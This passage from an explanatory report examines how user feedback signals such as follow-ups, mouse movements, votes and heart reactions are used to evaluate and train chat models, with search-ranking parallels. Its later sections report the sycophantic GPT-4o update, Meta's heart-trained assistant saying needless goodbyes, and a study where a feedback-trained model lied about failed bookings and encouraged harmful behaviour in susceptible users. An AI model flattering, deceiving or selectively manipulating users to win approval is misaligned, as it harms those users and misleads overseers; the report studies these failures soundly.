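This weakens the negative findings of Liu and colleagues, who relied on model judges throughout, but it doesn't reverse them. Don-Yehiya and colleagues tested repairs to individual responses and trained no models, so their expectation that the results will carry over to training remains untested.

Their method also shows how often a complaint reflects something other than a bad response. Before testing the real complaints, they removed those that would not apply to everyone who asked the same question. For example, a user who asks for a pasta recipe might then say it should be vegan. The recipe may have been excellent, but the user hadn't mentioned the restriction. Only 47.9% of the complaints passed this filter. A person who reviewed 165 of the filter's decisions agreed with 86% of them. An operator who counts every correction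 as a failure of the model will therefore often be wrong.

### Mouse and eye movements

Users who write nothing after a response still read it and move the mouse. Chang and colleagues, whose reading experiment with paid workers came up earlier, tested whether mouse and eye movements predict which of two responses a person prefers. Their dataset, IFLLM, records the position of each worker's mouse and gaze about ten times a second. The workers also stated their preferences, so the researchers could check each prediction against the worker's own choice.

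They trained a random forest, a standard method that combines many decision trees, on measures such as how far into each response the worker had read and for how long. On 695 pairs, where guessing would be right about half the time, the results were as follows:

| Information used | Correct predictions |
|---|---|
| Text of the responses | 55% |
| Gaze, with basic features of the text | 61% |
| Mouse, with basic features of the text | 63% |
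| Gaze and mouse, with basic features of the text | 64% |

The increase from 55% to 64% is evidence that behaviour contains information the text doesn't. But the size of the gain is uncertain because of how the researchers chose their measures. They ran the random forest on all the data, kept the 50 most useful measures, and only then split the data into training and test sets. The test pairs therefore influenced which measures were kept, which tends to inflate accuracy. With every measure kept, accuracy was 61%. The gain is probably between five and nine points.

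Predicting the quality of a single response was much harder. The workers rated some responses from 1 to 5, and mouse and gaze data explained only about 5% of the variation in those scores. This may be partly because workers rarely changed their score within a session. Still, Joachims and colleagues found a similar pattern in search, where clicks were poor measures of an individual link's quality but worked well for comparing links.

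How closely the mouse follows reading depends on the design of the page. Long responses overflowed their text boxes, so workers had to put the mouse over a box to scroll it, and the mouse then followed their reading closely. On short responses, which needed no scrolling, mouse position was only weakly related to reading. The same measurements might be much less useful in a product that scrolls the whole page instead of separate boxes.

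Chang and colleagues also used the predictions to train eight small models, and had GPT-4.1 mini score the responses out of 10. Training on predictions from mouse movements improved the average score by 0.35 points, compared with 0.12 for predictions from the text. Adding gaze made the predictions more accurate but reduced the improvement to 0.19. Paid workers preferred the responses of a model trained with both signals, but they compared responses to only 30 prompts from one of the eight models, and the people whose movements supplied the signal didn't judge the trained models' responses.

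These workers also differed from ordinary users because they chose topics from a list, had to ask at least three questions, and knew that the researchers were recording them. Most didn't need the answers themselves, so their choices show which response they preferred but are weak evidence of whether either would have satisfied someone who did. Twenty-seven people completed 80% of the tasks, so it is uncertain how well the method would work on a new person.

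Eye tracking intrudes most on privacy because it needs a camera, but it adds the least, raising accuracy by only about one and a half points over the mouse alone. A website can record mouse movement without the user noticing. Chang and colleagues warn that their work might encourage companies to track either signal without consent. The workers in their study agreed to the recording, and the researchers stored no video.

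Conversation logs raise a different concern because what people write can reveal far more about them than where they point the mouse. Liu and colleagues warn that training on dialogues could leak private information, and they ask others to use their method only for research. An operator who searches logs for complaints has to handle the whole conversation, including anything private the user shared before complaining.

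### Steering a model by past follow-ups

An assistant can also use feedback to adapt to one person. If someone keeps asking for shorter answers, the assistant could start giving them without being asked. *UPSHIFT* (Wang, Lizhanhao and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to do this without retraining the model or storing a written description of the user.

A language model represents text internally as long lists of numbers. For each past conversation, UPSHIFT takes the numbers for the response after the user's follow-ups and subtracts those for the first response. It averages these differences over the user's conversations to get a direction, *v*. When the user asks something new, the software adds a small multiple of that direction to the model's internal state:

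new state = old state + α × *v*

The number α controls how strongly this steers the response. The method assumes that follow-ups are, on average, attempts to get a more satisfying response. A single follow-up may be a new question or a correction of fact, but the method assumes that such differences cancel out over many conversations, leaving what the user consistently wants.

The test used two Qwen3 models and 40 simulated users. A language model played each user, based on a public LinkedIn profile, and held 60 conversations with the assistant. Another model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, read the same profile and judged which responses to new topics that person would prefer. These judgments were summarized as Elo ratings, which are also used to rank chess players. With the best settings, the rating rose from 1364 to 1605 for the smaller model and from 1342 to 1592 for the larger. By the usual Elo formula,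 a gap of this size means winning about 80% of direct comparisons.

The profiles described people's careers but not how they like their answers, so one model had to invent those preferences and another had to guess them from the same profile. The high ratings therefore show that the method can capture what language models expect an accountant, for example, to want, but not that it would satisfy a real accountant. The simulated users in *PRISM-X* had a position bias that real people didn't share, which was already a reason for caution.

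It is also unclear how much of the gain came from personalization. For five of the simulated users, Wang and colleagues compared steering with the user's own direction to steering with other users' directions. The user's own direction did better by 32 to 105 points, less than half of the roughly 240 points that the best setting gained over no steering. Much of the improvement may therefore have come from changes that most of the simulated users would like. The researchers also caution that real users may prefer flattery, unjustified confidence or unsafe content, so a method shouldn't always follow those preferences.

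### Signals checked against users' own reports

Time spent on a clicked page is the best-supported sign of satisfaction, because researchers have compared it with searchers' own ratings. Those ratings also suggest that the usual time threshold is too low. Leaving without a click can mean that the searcher was satisfied, as participants in the phone study reported, but it isn't a reliable sign.

In chat, mouse and gaze data predicted the stated preferences of paid workers somewhat better than chance. Follow-up messages have weaker support as a measure of satisfaction. Two of Liu and colleagues' annotators mostly agreed on which messages were positive, negative or neither (a kappa of 0.74), so people can recognize a complaint, but an operator can't infer from this how users felt when they wrote nothing. The satisfaction labels used in *DRIFT* come a little closer to measuring satisfaction because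 their criteria derive from users' thumbs ratings.

In this evidence, it remains an assumption that regenerating a response, staying silent or returning the next day shows how satisfied a user was. Chang and colleagues cite studies that improved models with users' edits, clicks and copying, which suggests that these actions contain useful information. But improving a model this way doesn't show that a particular user who copied a paragraph was happy with it. Bing's preference for sessions per user also rested on the reasoning that satisfied people come back more often, but Kohavi and colleagues didn't test this by asking users.

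## Do the responses that users prefer serve them better?

Even a user who explicitly states a preference may prefer the worse response. In search, a click measures how useful a page looks from its search result, since the user hasn't seen the page yet. A chat user can read the whole response before choosing, but still has to take much of it on trust, including facts they can't check and advice whose results they won't see for weeks.

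### Attractive titles in search

*Beyond position bias* (Yue, Patel and Roehrig, 2010) tested on Google's search engine whether attractive summaries make results look more relevant than they are, and found substantial evidence that clicks favour results with more attractive titles. Linden (2010), in *Google on presentation bias in search*, describes the method as A/B tests of how bold type in titles and extracts changed the share of searchers who clicked. Bold type doesn't alter the page behind a link, so any extra clicks it attracts are a response to the link's appearance.

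Interleaving can't remove this bias. Suppose two rankers each propose an equally useful page about bread that won't rise. One page is titled "Why your dough stays flat, and how to fix it tonight", and the other "Notes on yeast fermentation". A coin toss gives each page the top position equally often, but the first page keeps its more appealing title in either position. Its ranker therefore collects more clicks, however long the test runs.

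Some of a link's appeal comes from the search engine rather than the page. As Clarke (2007) noted, the engine can take the title from the page's header or its text, and can choose an extract that summarizes the whole page or one that relates it to the query.

An operator who knows what makes a caption attractive can try to correct for it. *Captions and Biases in Diagnostic Search* studies captions that might alarm people with medical worries. A model predicted clicks significantly better when it took alarming content into account, and the paper proposes giving less weight to clicks on results with such captions. For example, if an alarming caption drew 1.5 times as many clicks as a neutral one for the same page, each click could count as two-thirds of a click. Search researchers make the same kind of correction for position. Such corrections work only for features that someone has measured.

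Chat responses have their own equivalents of an attractive title. Length suggests that a response is thorough, headings and lists suggest that it is organized, and citations suggest that its facts were checked. These features can be signs of a good response, but a model can also produce them without the qualities they suggest.

### Citations that don't support the claim

Citations allow the most direct test of whether the responses users prefer serve them better, because researchers can open the cited page and see whether it supports the claim. In *Search Arena*, Miroyan, Wu and colleagues (2025) checked citations this way for part of a larger version of Arena's data on models that search the web. Between 18 March and 8 May 2025, the site collected 24,069 conversations and 12,652 votes from 11,650 users in 136 countries. Each user compared two anonymous models in random left–right order.

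The researchers took about 800 conversations, 100 for each of eight kinds of request. A language model split the responses into separate claims, matched each claim with the source cited for it, and labelled the source as supporting the claim, contradicting it, or irrelevant to it. The researchers then counted the claims with each label in every response and added the counts to a Bradley–Terry model to see whether they correlated with winning votes.

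Each coefficient in the table is the change in the log-odds of winning when the two responses differ by one unit on a rescaled measure. The last column converts this into a win rate for two models that are otherwise equal.

| Feature of the response | Coefficient | Win rate with one unit more |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 0.334 | 58% |
| Number of citations | 0.209 | 55% |
| Claims with a supporting source | 0.29 | 57% |
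| Claims with an irrelevant source | 0.27 | 57% |

Voters rewarded irrelevant citations almost as much as supporting ones. Contradicting citations had no significant effect, which could mean that voters didn't notice them or that there were too few to detect an effect.

The obvious explanation is that few voters opened the links, since chatbot users seldom do. A voter who doesn't open the source sees a confident sentence followed by a reference, whether or not the citation is relevant. Many of the irrelevant citations were also hard to spot. Miroyan and colleagues inspected them and found sources on loosely related subjects, invented connections, and claims that differed subtly from what the source said.

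Miroyan and colleagues stress that their analysis is correlational, so it doesn't prove that irrelevant citations win votes. Longer responses make more claims, so they tend to have more citations, both supporting and irrelevant. The coefficients for both kinds of citation could therefore partly reflect voters' preference for longer responses. An experiment could test the effect of irrelevant citations by showing voters the same response with and without them.

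Voters also did not simply choose the response with the most references. Reasoning models, which work through a problem before responding, cited fewer sources than similar models without reasoning, yet the top three models on the leaderboard were all reasoning models, with average win rates above 60%. Records of their intermediate reasoning showed that they discarded irrelevant pages, so they may have won on better content.

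### How style adjustment works

Arena tries to separate style from the rest of a response's quality by adding style to the formula behind its leaderboard. The method resembles the correction for position, with a term for each stylistic difference. For length alone, the formula is:

log-odds that A wins = (score of A − score of B) + β × (length of A's response − length of B's response)

The length difference is rescaled, and β is the effect of one unit of it. The software fits β and the scores together to the votes. The adjusted scores estimate how the models would compare if their responses were equally long.

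Suppose A's response is one unit longer than B's in 80% of comparisons and one unit shorter in the other 20%. If β is 0.334 and A's score is 0.10 higher than B's, the votes would look like this:

| | Share of comparisons | Log-odds that A wins | A's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| A's response is longer | 80% | 0.434 | 60.7% |
| A's response is shorter | 20% | −0.234 | 44.2% |
| All comparisons | 100% | | 57.4% |

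The average of the two log-odds, 0.10, is the difference between the scores. Half the difference between the two log-odds, 0.334, is the effect of length. If the responses were equally long, A would win only 52.5% of the time, so most of its lead came from writing longer responses.

This calculation needs comparisons in which A's response was shorter than B's. If A's responses were always one unit longer, the software couldn't separate the effect of the model from the effect of length using only votes between A and B. It would have to use a β estimated from votes between other models, on the assumption that β is the same for A and B.

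Arena analyzed about 7,000 Search Arena votes, adjusting for response length, number of citations and kinds of source together. The scores of the top six models all fell, while the others barely changed. Adjusting for the number of citations alone left several models sharing ranks. So some of the leaders' advantage was associated with style, though the adjustment can't show whether they deserved that advantage.

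A long response may win because it includes a step that the short one left out. The regression shows only that longer responses win more often, so β combines any mistaken preference for length with the value of the extra content. Subtracting the whole effect penalizes a model for being thorough. The same problem arises with citations. One of Perplexity's models won 63.9% of its votes on average when it could retrieve more web pages, compared with 57.6% at the medium setting. Retrieving more pages produces more citations but can also improve the answer.

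The adjustment also uses the same average effect of length for every request. Miroyan and colleagues found a length coefficient of 0.156 for simple factual questions, compared with 0.334 for all requests. Using 0.334 everywhere would penalize long answers too much on factual questions and too little on some other requests. A team could fit a separate β for each kind of request, but it would need enough votes of each kind.

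If nobody has measured a feature, its effect on votes stays in the scores. Arena's adjustment covers length, citations and sources, but not whether a response flatters the user or sounds more certain than it should. A team could measure flattery and add it to the formula. False claims are harder to adjust for. If voters can't tell that a claim is false, their votes don't reveal the error, so someone has to check the claim.

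### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

Sycophancy means agreeing with or flattering users at the expense of accuracy or their own interests. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then one of the models behind ChatGPT, and the new version was markedly more sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI withdrew it within days and published an unusually detailed account of what had gone wrong.

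OpenAI trains ChatGPT's models partly by reinforcement learning, which makes responses more likely if they score well on a combination of reward signals. These signals reflect, for example, whether a response is correct, helpful and safe, whether it follows the company's written principles, and whether users like it. The developers choose how much weight each signal gets.

The April update combined changes meant to make better use of user feedback, memory of past conversations and newer data. One of these changes was the new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately. In OpenAI's early assessment, the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

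For example, suppose a user asks for an opinion on a weak business plan. A frank response scores 0.8 on the main signal and 0.3 on the signal from users' ratings, while a flattering one scores 0.6 and 0.7.

| Weight of users' ratings | Total for the frank response | Total for the flattering response |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| 20% | 0.70 | 0.62 |
| 40% | 0.60 | 0.64 |

The main signal always scores the frank response higher, but training rewards flattery once users' ratings count for more than a third of the total. A modest change in the weights can therefore reverse what the model learns, especially if several changes have the same effect.

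OpenAI writes that user feedback "can sometimes favor more agreeable responses" and probably amplified the shift, but it doesn't claim to have proved that the ratings caused the problem. It also saw memory make sycophancy worse in some cases, but had no evidence that this happened broadly. Measuring how much the ratings contributed would require an experiment that removed only that signal, and OpenAI's account doesn't report one.

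Before release, the new model did well in OpenAI's offline evaluations, which run a model on prepared sets of tasks in areas including mathematics, coding, chat and personality. OpenAI's release process had no test for sycophancy, although the company was researching related problems, such as emotional reliance on the assistant.

The A/B tests also suggested that the small number of users who tried the model liked it. These tests were a weak check on this failure because they relied partly on thumbs ratings, which had also gone into the training. A model that had learned to earn approval by flattery would probably get good ratings in the tests too.

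OpenAI's expert testers spend time talking with each new model before launch, and some of them said that this one's behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI had not asked them to look for sycophancy, although it had been discussing the risk for some time, and some were more concerned about a change in tone and style. The update had good test results, and OpenAI launched it despite a few testers' impressions because users had responded well. The company later called this the wrong decision.

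The release began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. OpenAI then monitored early use and internal signals, including user feedback, and by Sunday it was clear the model wasn't behaving as intended. Late that night, it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives with every conversation. This reduced much of the harm while OpenAI prepared to restore the earlier version. The rollback began on Monday and took about 24 hours.

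OpenAI's first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), blamed too much attention to short-term feedback and too little to how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. It also described learning from thumbs ratings as part of how the company normally shapes its models. A fuller account three days later described the reward signal based on thumbs ratings as new in this update. Both can be true if OpenAI had previously used the ratings in some other way, but neither account explains this.

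The company promised to add tests for sycophancy and to let problems with a model's behaviour block a launch, even when A/B tests look good. These problems include deception, unreliability and false statements presented as fact. It also said it would give more weight to expert testers, improve its evaluations and A/B tests, and in some cases let volunteers try a model first. It promised to announce even subtle updates and to list their known limitations.

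A version that test users liked may have become unacceptable within days because people enjoy flattery in one response but tire of it over many. People may also go on enjoying flattery while it harms them, in which case the harm would never show up in their ratings. Or the test may have had too few users, or users too unlike the people who objected after launch. OpenAI published no figures that would distinguish these explanations, and it didn't report how the model's advice affected anyone's judgment or conduct.

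More frequent use wouldn't have shown that the preferred responses served users better. Bing's users searched more when a bug made its results worse, and people might return to an assistant because it gives good advice or because it always takes their side. To find out whether flattery harms people, researchers would have to assign them at random to a frank or a flattering assistant and examine their decisions as well as their ratings.

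### What users know and outside judges don't

This doesn't mean someone else should choose for the users. Outside judges also make mistakes, and they usually know less about the request, because even a long prompt leaves much unsaid. Miroyan and colleagues therefore treat the preferred response as the one that suited that user, not as the objectively correct one. Many of the complaints that Don-Yehiya and colleagues filtered out concerned personal requirements an outside judge couldn't have known about.

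Miroyan and colleagues asked three experts to judge 100 of the comparisons that users had voted on. Leaving out ties, the experts agreed with the users 68% of the time, where chance would give 50%. So users weren't voting at random, but the figure doesn't show who was right when they disagreed. If either group was always right, the other chose the better response 68% of the time. If both were equally accurate and made their mistakes independently, each was right 80% of the time, since they would both be right in 64% of cases and both wrong in 4%. With so few comparisons, the 68% could easily be off by nine points in either direction.

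Users' votes may be a better guide to which sources serve them than the sources' reputations are. Responses that cited Wikipedia did slightly worse than others, while those that cited technical sites, community platforms and social media did slightly better. Miroyan and colleagues suggest that Wikipedia's articles are often too long and general for the question, or too old for a request about current events. In one case, a user asked about sports news, and a response that relied on Wikipedia lost to one that cited a news outlet's sports pages, which were more up to date.

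Voters also respond to substance when there are no citations to sway them. Miroyan and colleagues entered two versions of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro in Arena's ordinary chat comparison, one with web search and one without, and hid the search version's citations. The 544 comparisons split almost evenly, with 143 votes for the version with search, 156 for the one without, and 245 ties. But on factual questions, voters preferred the version with search, with a reported p-value of 0.012.

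That result is suggestive but not conclusive. The reported p-values match one-sided tests, so the usual two-sided figure would be about 0.024. The team also looked at several kinds of request, which makes one low p-value less surprising. Search also gave the responses more exact dates, names and statistics, and voters may like these details without knowing whether they are right. Still, people had some ability to recognize the better-informed answer without seeing any references.

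Overruling users also raises a moral objection. Someone who asks for encouragement the night before an exam knows what they want, and an operator who decides that they need a frank assessment instead is imposing its own taste. The same applies to people who like long explanations. OpenAI withdrew a version of its model that test users had liked, partly because the model's behaviour went against the company's written principles.

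A fair test is whether the user would still prefer the response if they knew what was wrong with it. Few people would still prefer a response after learning that its citations didn't support its claims, so marking it down respects what they wanted. This reasoning is safest when the fault is factual. With advice about a marriage or a career, the operator has to guess what a better-informed user would think, and could justify almost any preference of its own that way. The operator can avoid some of this guessing by telling the user about the fault, for example by flagging an unsupported citation, and letting them choose.

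### When users can judge for themselves

Preferences are most reliable when the user can see everything that matters before choosing. Someone who wants a warmer email is the best judge of which draft is warmer, and a reader who finds an explanation confusing can't be wrong about being confused. Their preferences are therefore direct evidence of whether a response met their need for a certain tone or a clear explanation. But a clear explanation can still be false, so a preference based on clarity shouldn't count as evidence of accuracy.

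Code is a little harder to judge, but programmers can run it to see whether it works, so a preference they state after using it is good evidence. In Copilot Arena, however, the median user chose a completion within seven seconds, before running anything. Running code also doesn't reveal every fault. The damaged database command in Don-Yehiya and colleagues' tests would have run without an error message and deleted active accounts along with inactive ones.

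Votes are much weaker evidence about facts that users can't check. Suppose that 20% of model A's responses and 10% of model B's contain a serious error, and that these errors are independent. A voter who notices an error in only one response chooses the other. In all other cases, A wins 55% of the votes because its responses are longer and have more citations.

| Share of errors that voters notice | A's win rate |
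|---|---|
| 25% | 53.4% |
| 50% | 51.8% |
| 79% | 50.0% |
| 100% | 48.7% |

Although A makes twice as many serious errors, it wins unless voters notice about four-fifths of the errors. The exact figures depend on the assumptions, but a small advantage in style can outweigh a large difference in accuracy if people miss most mistakes. Experts would notice more mistakes, so the two models could rank differently on medical questions depending on whether doctors or other people asked them.

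Effects that appear later are even harder for users to judge, because the evidence doesn't exist when they vote. A baker who tests the yeast in warm water will know within the hour whether the advice was good, but someone who asks whether to confront a colleague may not know for months, and even then won't know what would have happened otherwise. After the GPT-4o episode, OpenAI wrote that people were using ChatGPT for deeply personal advice much more than they had a year earlier, and that this hadn't been a primary focus of its safety work. A rating given at the end of such a conversation can show whether the user felt understood, but not whether the advice was wise.

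A single response often calls for both kinds of judgment. A user who describes chest pain can tell whether the response is kind and easy to follow, but probably not whether it missed a sign of heart disease, and they can cast only one vote on both.

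## What happens when the feedback trains the next model?

If a company uses a biased signal only to compare two finished models, it risks choosing the wrong one. For example, if users reward warm goodbyes, it may release the warmer model even though the other is more helpful. But the comparison changes neither model, and a better test can reverse the decision. Training on the same signal makes the model do more of whatever users reward. Warm goodbyes can become more common than in either original model, and the next batch of feedback comes from people talking to the changed model.

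When feedback on a model's responses trains the next model, the result is a feedback loop, because the system's outputs shape the training data for its next version. Search engines had such loops long before chat assistants did, and search researchers found ways to break them.

### How the worse page stays on top

*Reducing Popularity Influence by Addressing Position Bias* (2024) describes a feedback loop in systems that rank or recommend items. A deployed model skews the data, the skew affects the models trained on that data, and the company then deploys them. The paper names position bias as the most prominent cause.

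Suppose a search engine has two pages for the query "bread won't rise". Of the searchers who look at page A, 40% find it relevant and click. Of those who look at page B, the better page, 50% do. A happens to start on top, where 90% of searchers look, and B starts second, where only 30% look. In each round, 1,000 people search, and the engine then retrains its ranker to put the page with more total clicks on top.

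| Round | On top | Clicks on A | Clicks on B | A's total lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 360 | 150 | 210 |
| 2 | A | 360 | 150 | 420 |
| 3 | A | 360 | 150 | 630 |

A's lead grows every round, so more data only makes the wrong order look more certain.

Analytis, Gelastopoulos and Stojic (2019), in *Ranking-based rich-get-richer processes*, prove that when pages are ranked by past clicks and rank affects the next click, the order eventually stops changing under fairly general conditions. In one of their examples, a page's chance of getting the next click is proportional to its own appeal plus a bonus for its current rank. Suppose page A has an appeal of 4, page B has an appeal of 5, and only first place earns a bonus. If the bonus is 3, B gets 8 of every 12 clicks when it is on top, and A gets 7 of every 12 when it is. Whichever page is ahead tends to pull further ahead, so early luck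 can decide the order permanently. If the bonus is only 0.5, A gets less than half the clicks even when on top (4.5 of every 9.5), so B eventually overtakes it and stays ahead. The less appealing page can hold first place permanently only if the bonus is larger than the difference in appeal.

New pages are at a particular disadvantage because they start with no clicks. *Shuffling a Stacked Deck* (Pandey, Roy and colleagues, 2005) cites an estimate from Cho and Roy's *Impact Of Search Engines On Page Popularity* that a good page can take more than 60 times as long to become widely known when people rely heavily on a search engine that ranks by popularity. The baseline was a simulated world in which people found pages only by browsing.

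### Breaking the loop in search

One remedy is to randomize the order. If each page in the example is on top for half of the searches, A gets 240 clicks per thousand searches and B gets 300. The click counts then show that B is better, and the engineers don't need to know how often people look at each position. Random order yields 540 clicks in total, compared with 570 when B is always on top and 510 when A is. So randomizing loses clicks once the engine has the right order, but it is better than keeping the wrong one.

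Pandey and colleagues propose randomizing only part of the results page. Their scheme places pages that nobody has visited yet in a separate pool and leaves the top result, or the top few, unrandomized. It fills each remaining position by flipping a biased coin to choose between the next page on the popular list and a random page from the pool. Analysis and simulations suggested that a modest amount of randomness improves the average quality of what people see, while too much pushes good pages below untested ones.

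They also tried a simpler version on a website of jokes and quotations with 962 volunteers over 45 days. One group saw items ranked strictly by popularity. The other group saw a popularity ranking with new items inserted just below position 20. The second group's share of "funny" votes was about 60% higher. Jokes are an easy case, since a reader knows at once whether one is funny.

*To Model or to Intervene* (2019) describes the other remedy, which leaves the order alone and weights the clicks. It uses the correction from the examination model, dividing each result's clicks by the probability that a searcher looked at its position. After round 1 in the example, A's 360 clicks become 360 ÷ 0.9 = 400 and B's 150 become 150 ÷ 0.3 = 500, so the ranker moves B to the top for round 2. There B gets 450 clicks and A gets 120. The weighted counts are again 500 for B and 400 for A, so B stays on top.

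The engineers need to know how often people look at each position. *Unbiased Learning-to-Rank with Biased Feedback* describes how to estimate this by swapping the top result with one further down in a small share of searches. If searchers click on the same page 36% of the time in first place and 12% in second, they look at second place a third as often. The engineers need only this ratio, because multiplying every weight by the same number doesn't change the order.

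The researchers tested this on a live search engine for scientific articles. They used seven days of random swaps to estimate the probabilities and 21 days of ordinary clicks to train two rankers, one with weights and one without. The lowest estimated probability was about 0.12, so a click there counted as much as about eight clicks in first place. They then compared the rankers by interleaving. The weighted ranker beat the unweighted one on 95 queries, lost on 60 and tied on 102. It also beat the engine's existing, hand-tuned ranker by 87 to 48, with 83 ties.

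In the same paper's simulations, collecting more clicks couldn't replace the correction. Five times as much training data improved the weighted ranker but not the unweighted one, whose remaining error came from bias rather than a shortage of clicks. With little data, the unweighted ranker did better, because weighting can give very large weights to a few accidental clicks far down the page. Capping the weights limits this problem and makes the results steadier, but brings back a little bias.

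### A language model can write something new

A ranker trained on clicks can only reorder existing documents. At worst, it puts a bad page first, and a later ranker can still promote the good one. Website owners do rewrite pages to win clicks, but the ranker doesn't write anything. A language model can produce text that no earlier model produced, including text whose only merit is that people approve of it.

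Randomized order and weighting are still useful for chat products that train on side-by-side votes, because they keep position bias out of the training data. But they correct only for whether users saw a response, so they don't correct for flattery, which wins approval even from people who read every word.

In search, random variation gives users a chance to discover a good page that nobody has seen. During training, a language model writes several different responses to a prompt, and training makes the highest-scoring ones more likely. Random variation among these responses can produce a clearer explanation, but it can also produce a compliment or a false reassurance that scores just as well.

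Developers try to control this through the training objective, the total that training tries to maximize:

total = main reward + *w* × user-feedback reward − *c* × drift from the starting model

The main reward covers qualities such as correctness and safety. Drift measures how far the new model's response probabilities have moved from the starting model's. It is the logarithm of the ratio of a response's new probability to its old one, averaged over the new model's responses. *w* sets how much users' feedback counts, and *c* sets the size of the penalty for drift.

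If training fully maximizes this total, each response's final probability is proportional to its starting probability times e^((main reward + *w* × user-feedback reward) / *c*). Suppose a model answers the question 99% of the time and says only a warm goodbye the other 1%. Answering earns a main reward of 1 and a user-feedback reward of 0, while the goodbye earns 0.5 and 1. The table gives the share of goodbyes after training.

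| *w* | Weak penalty (*c* = 0.1) | Stronger penalty (*c* = 0.2) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.007% | 0.08% |
| 0.5 | 1% | 1% |
| 0.7 | 7% | 3% |
| 1.0 | 60% | 11% |

Raising *w* can seem harmless up to a point and then change the model quickly. A developer who tried 0.5 and 0.7 under the weak penalty might not expect goodbyes to dominate at 1.0. A stronger penalty slows this change, but it also slows improvements that the starting model rarely produced.

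### Hearts and goodbyes at Meta

Meta ran this kind of experiment on real users of its assistant and published the results in 2025. Han and colleagues trained a reward model to predict heart reactions, using a million responses chosen so that 10% had received a heart. Given one response with a heart and one without, it scored the one with the heart higher about 85% of the time. It was poor at telling factual responses from non-factual ones, so the team expected it to improve only the assistant's tone and style.

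The team chose hearts partly because users who gave more of them were more likely to return to the product. A 10-percentage-point increase in the share of responses a new user hearted on the first day was associated with 8% higher odds of still being active in the second week, compared with 5% for thumbs-up. But people who already like the assistant may both give more hearts and come back more often, so this doesn't show that earning more hearts makes anyone return. Returning is also a measure of engagement, and Han and colleagues say they don't claim to optimize satisfaction directly.

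The team trained three versions of Llama 3 70B that differed only in the weight on hearts. The weights on helpfulness and safety stayed at 0.7 and 0.3. Each reward applied to its own set of prompts, which differs slightly from the formula above. At each training step, the model wrote four responses to a prompt, and the team used the best-scoring one to update it. They then randomly assigned each user to one version, with at least a million prompts per group.

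| | Baseline | Moderate | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight on hearts | 0 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Rise in hearts per message | – | 9.7% | 28% |
| Helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Safety violations on test prompts | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| Messages containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

Because hearts are rare, a 28% rise means about 280 more per million messages. The 95% interval for that rise is about 19% to 37%. For the smaller rise, it is 0.7% to 19%, which is probably too narrow because the calculation treats messages as independent, although one person can send many.

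The gains were largest in role-play, relationship support, and casual chat and companionship, where users already gave the most hearts. Both trained versions became more cheerful and used more exclamation marks, but their responses stayed about the same length.

The two trained versions also tended to end conversations. In the training data, messages with the word "bye" were twice as likely as average to get a heart, because users often give one when they are leaving. The reward model couldn't distinguish appropriate goodbyes from inappropriate ones. Both trained versions asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline, and the aggressive one sometimes said goodbye for no reason. When one user repeatedly typed gibberish, it said goodbye each time.

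Goodbyes can't directly account for much of the 28% gain. If the extra goodbyes drew hearts at twice the average rate, their increase from 0.72% to 2.8% of messages would raise the overall rate by only about 2%. They could have a larger effect by shortening conversations, because the test counted hearts per message. If a conversation gets one heart but shrinks from ten messages to eight, the rate rises by 25% without anyone being happier. Counting hearts per user would show how much of the gain came from shorter conversations.

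Han and colleagues suggest counting the heart score only when a response also scores well on helpfulness. In a weighted sum, a high enough heart score can make up for low helpfulness. Requiring a minimum helpfulness score would prevent that, though it depends on the helpfulness model giving low scores to responses with needless goodbyes.

The experiment covered only one round of feedback and training. A second round would use the new model's responses as training data, and the outcome would depend on how users had reacted to them. If users stopped giving hearts to needless goodbyes, a retrained reward model could learn that goodbyes no longer predict hearts, and they might become less common. If users kept giving them hearts, they would become more common. A company that kept training against the old reward model would not learn whether users' reactions had changed.

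### Harm aimed at a few users

An earlier experiment with simulated users produced much worse behaviour. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) repeatedly trained a small model, Llama 3 8B, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from other language models playing the users. After each round of training, the new model held the next conversations to be rated.

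In one setting, a user asks the assistant to book a ticket, but the booking tool fails and the user can't see the failure. Users usually gave a bad rating when the assistant admitted the error, so the model learned to claim that the booking had succeeded or to talk the user out of the trip. In another, users who wanted to do something harmful, such as returning to drugs, gave good ratings for encouragement, and the model learned to encourage them. The starting model had been trained for safety and rarely did any of this, yet the behaviour appeared within a few rounds.

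The researchers then made only 2% of the therapy-style users susceptible. The rest gave low ratings to responses that encouraged harmful behaviour. The model learned to distinguish the two groups by the users' background descriptions. It encouraged harmful behaviour in the susceptible users and gave everyone else appropriate advice.

Training favours this because it raises average approval. Suppose encouraging the susceptible 2% raises their approval from 20% to 80% and nothing changes for the others. Average approval rises by 0.02 × 60 = 1.2 percentage points. Encouraging everyone would lose far more approval among the other 98% than it gained among the 2%, so average approval is highest when the model treats the groups differently. In an A/B test of average ratings, the harmful model would score slightly higher than the original.

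The obvious safeguards worked poorly. Mixing in standard safety data, in some runs as much as 75% of the total, did little to reduce harmful behaviour in the therapy conversations, although the model scored better on public tests of sycophancy and toxicity. Using GPT-4o mini to remove harmful conversations from the training data helped in some settings. But in the booking task, the model stopped lying about the ticket and instead learned to steer users away from booking, which is harder to detect.

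These results show what such training can do when the feedback rewards it, but not how often real feedback does. The researchers designed the simulated ratings, and for the susceptible users they instructed a model to write descriptions implying that the person was gullible or too dependent on the chatbot. They report that the effect persisted with less obvious cues. They tested no real users, partly for ethical reasons. But they point to a study by Wen and colleagues from the same year, in which training on human feedback led models to mislead the people who judged their answers to factual and coding questions.

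The models are now old and were small even then. The effects seen in real products since then look milder. Meta's assistant became cheerful and quick to say goodbye, and the GPT-4o update of April 2025 flattered people so broadly that users noticed within days. Neither case rules out targeting, since a change that affects one user in fifty is easy to miss in an average. Meta compared its versions by type of conversation, but finding this kind of harm would also require comparing them by type of user and reading the responses that the most vulnerable people receive.

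### Code editors that retrain several times a day

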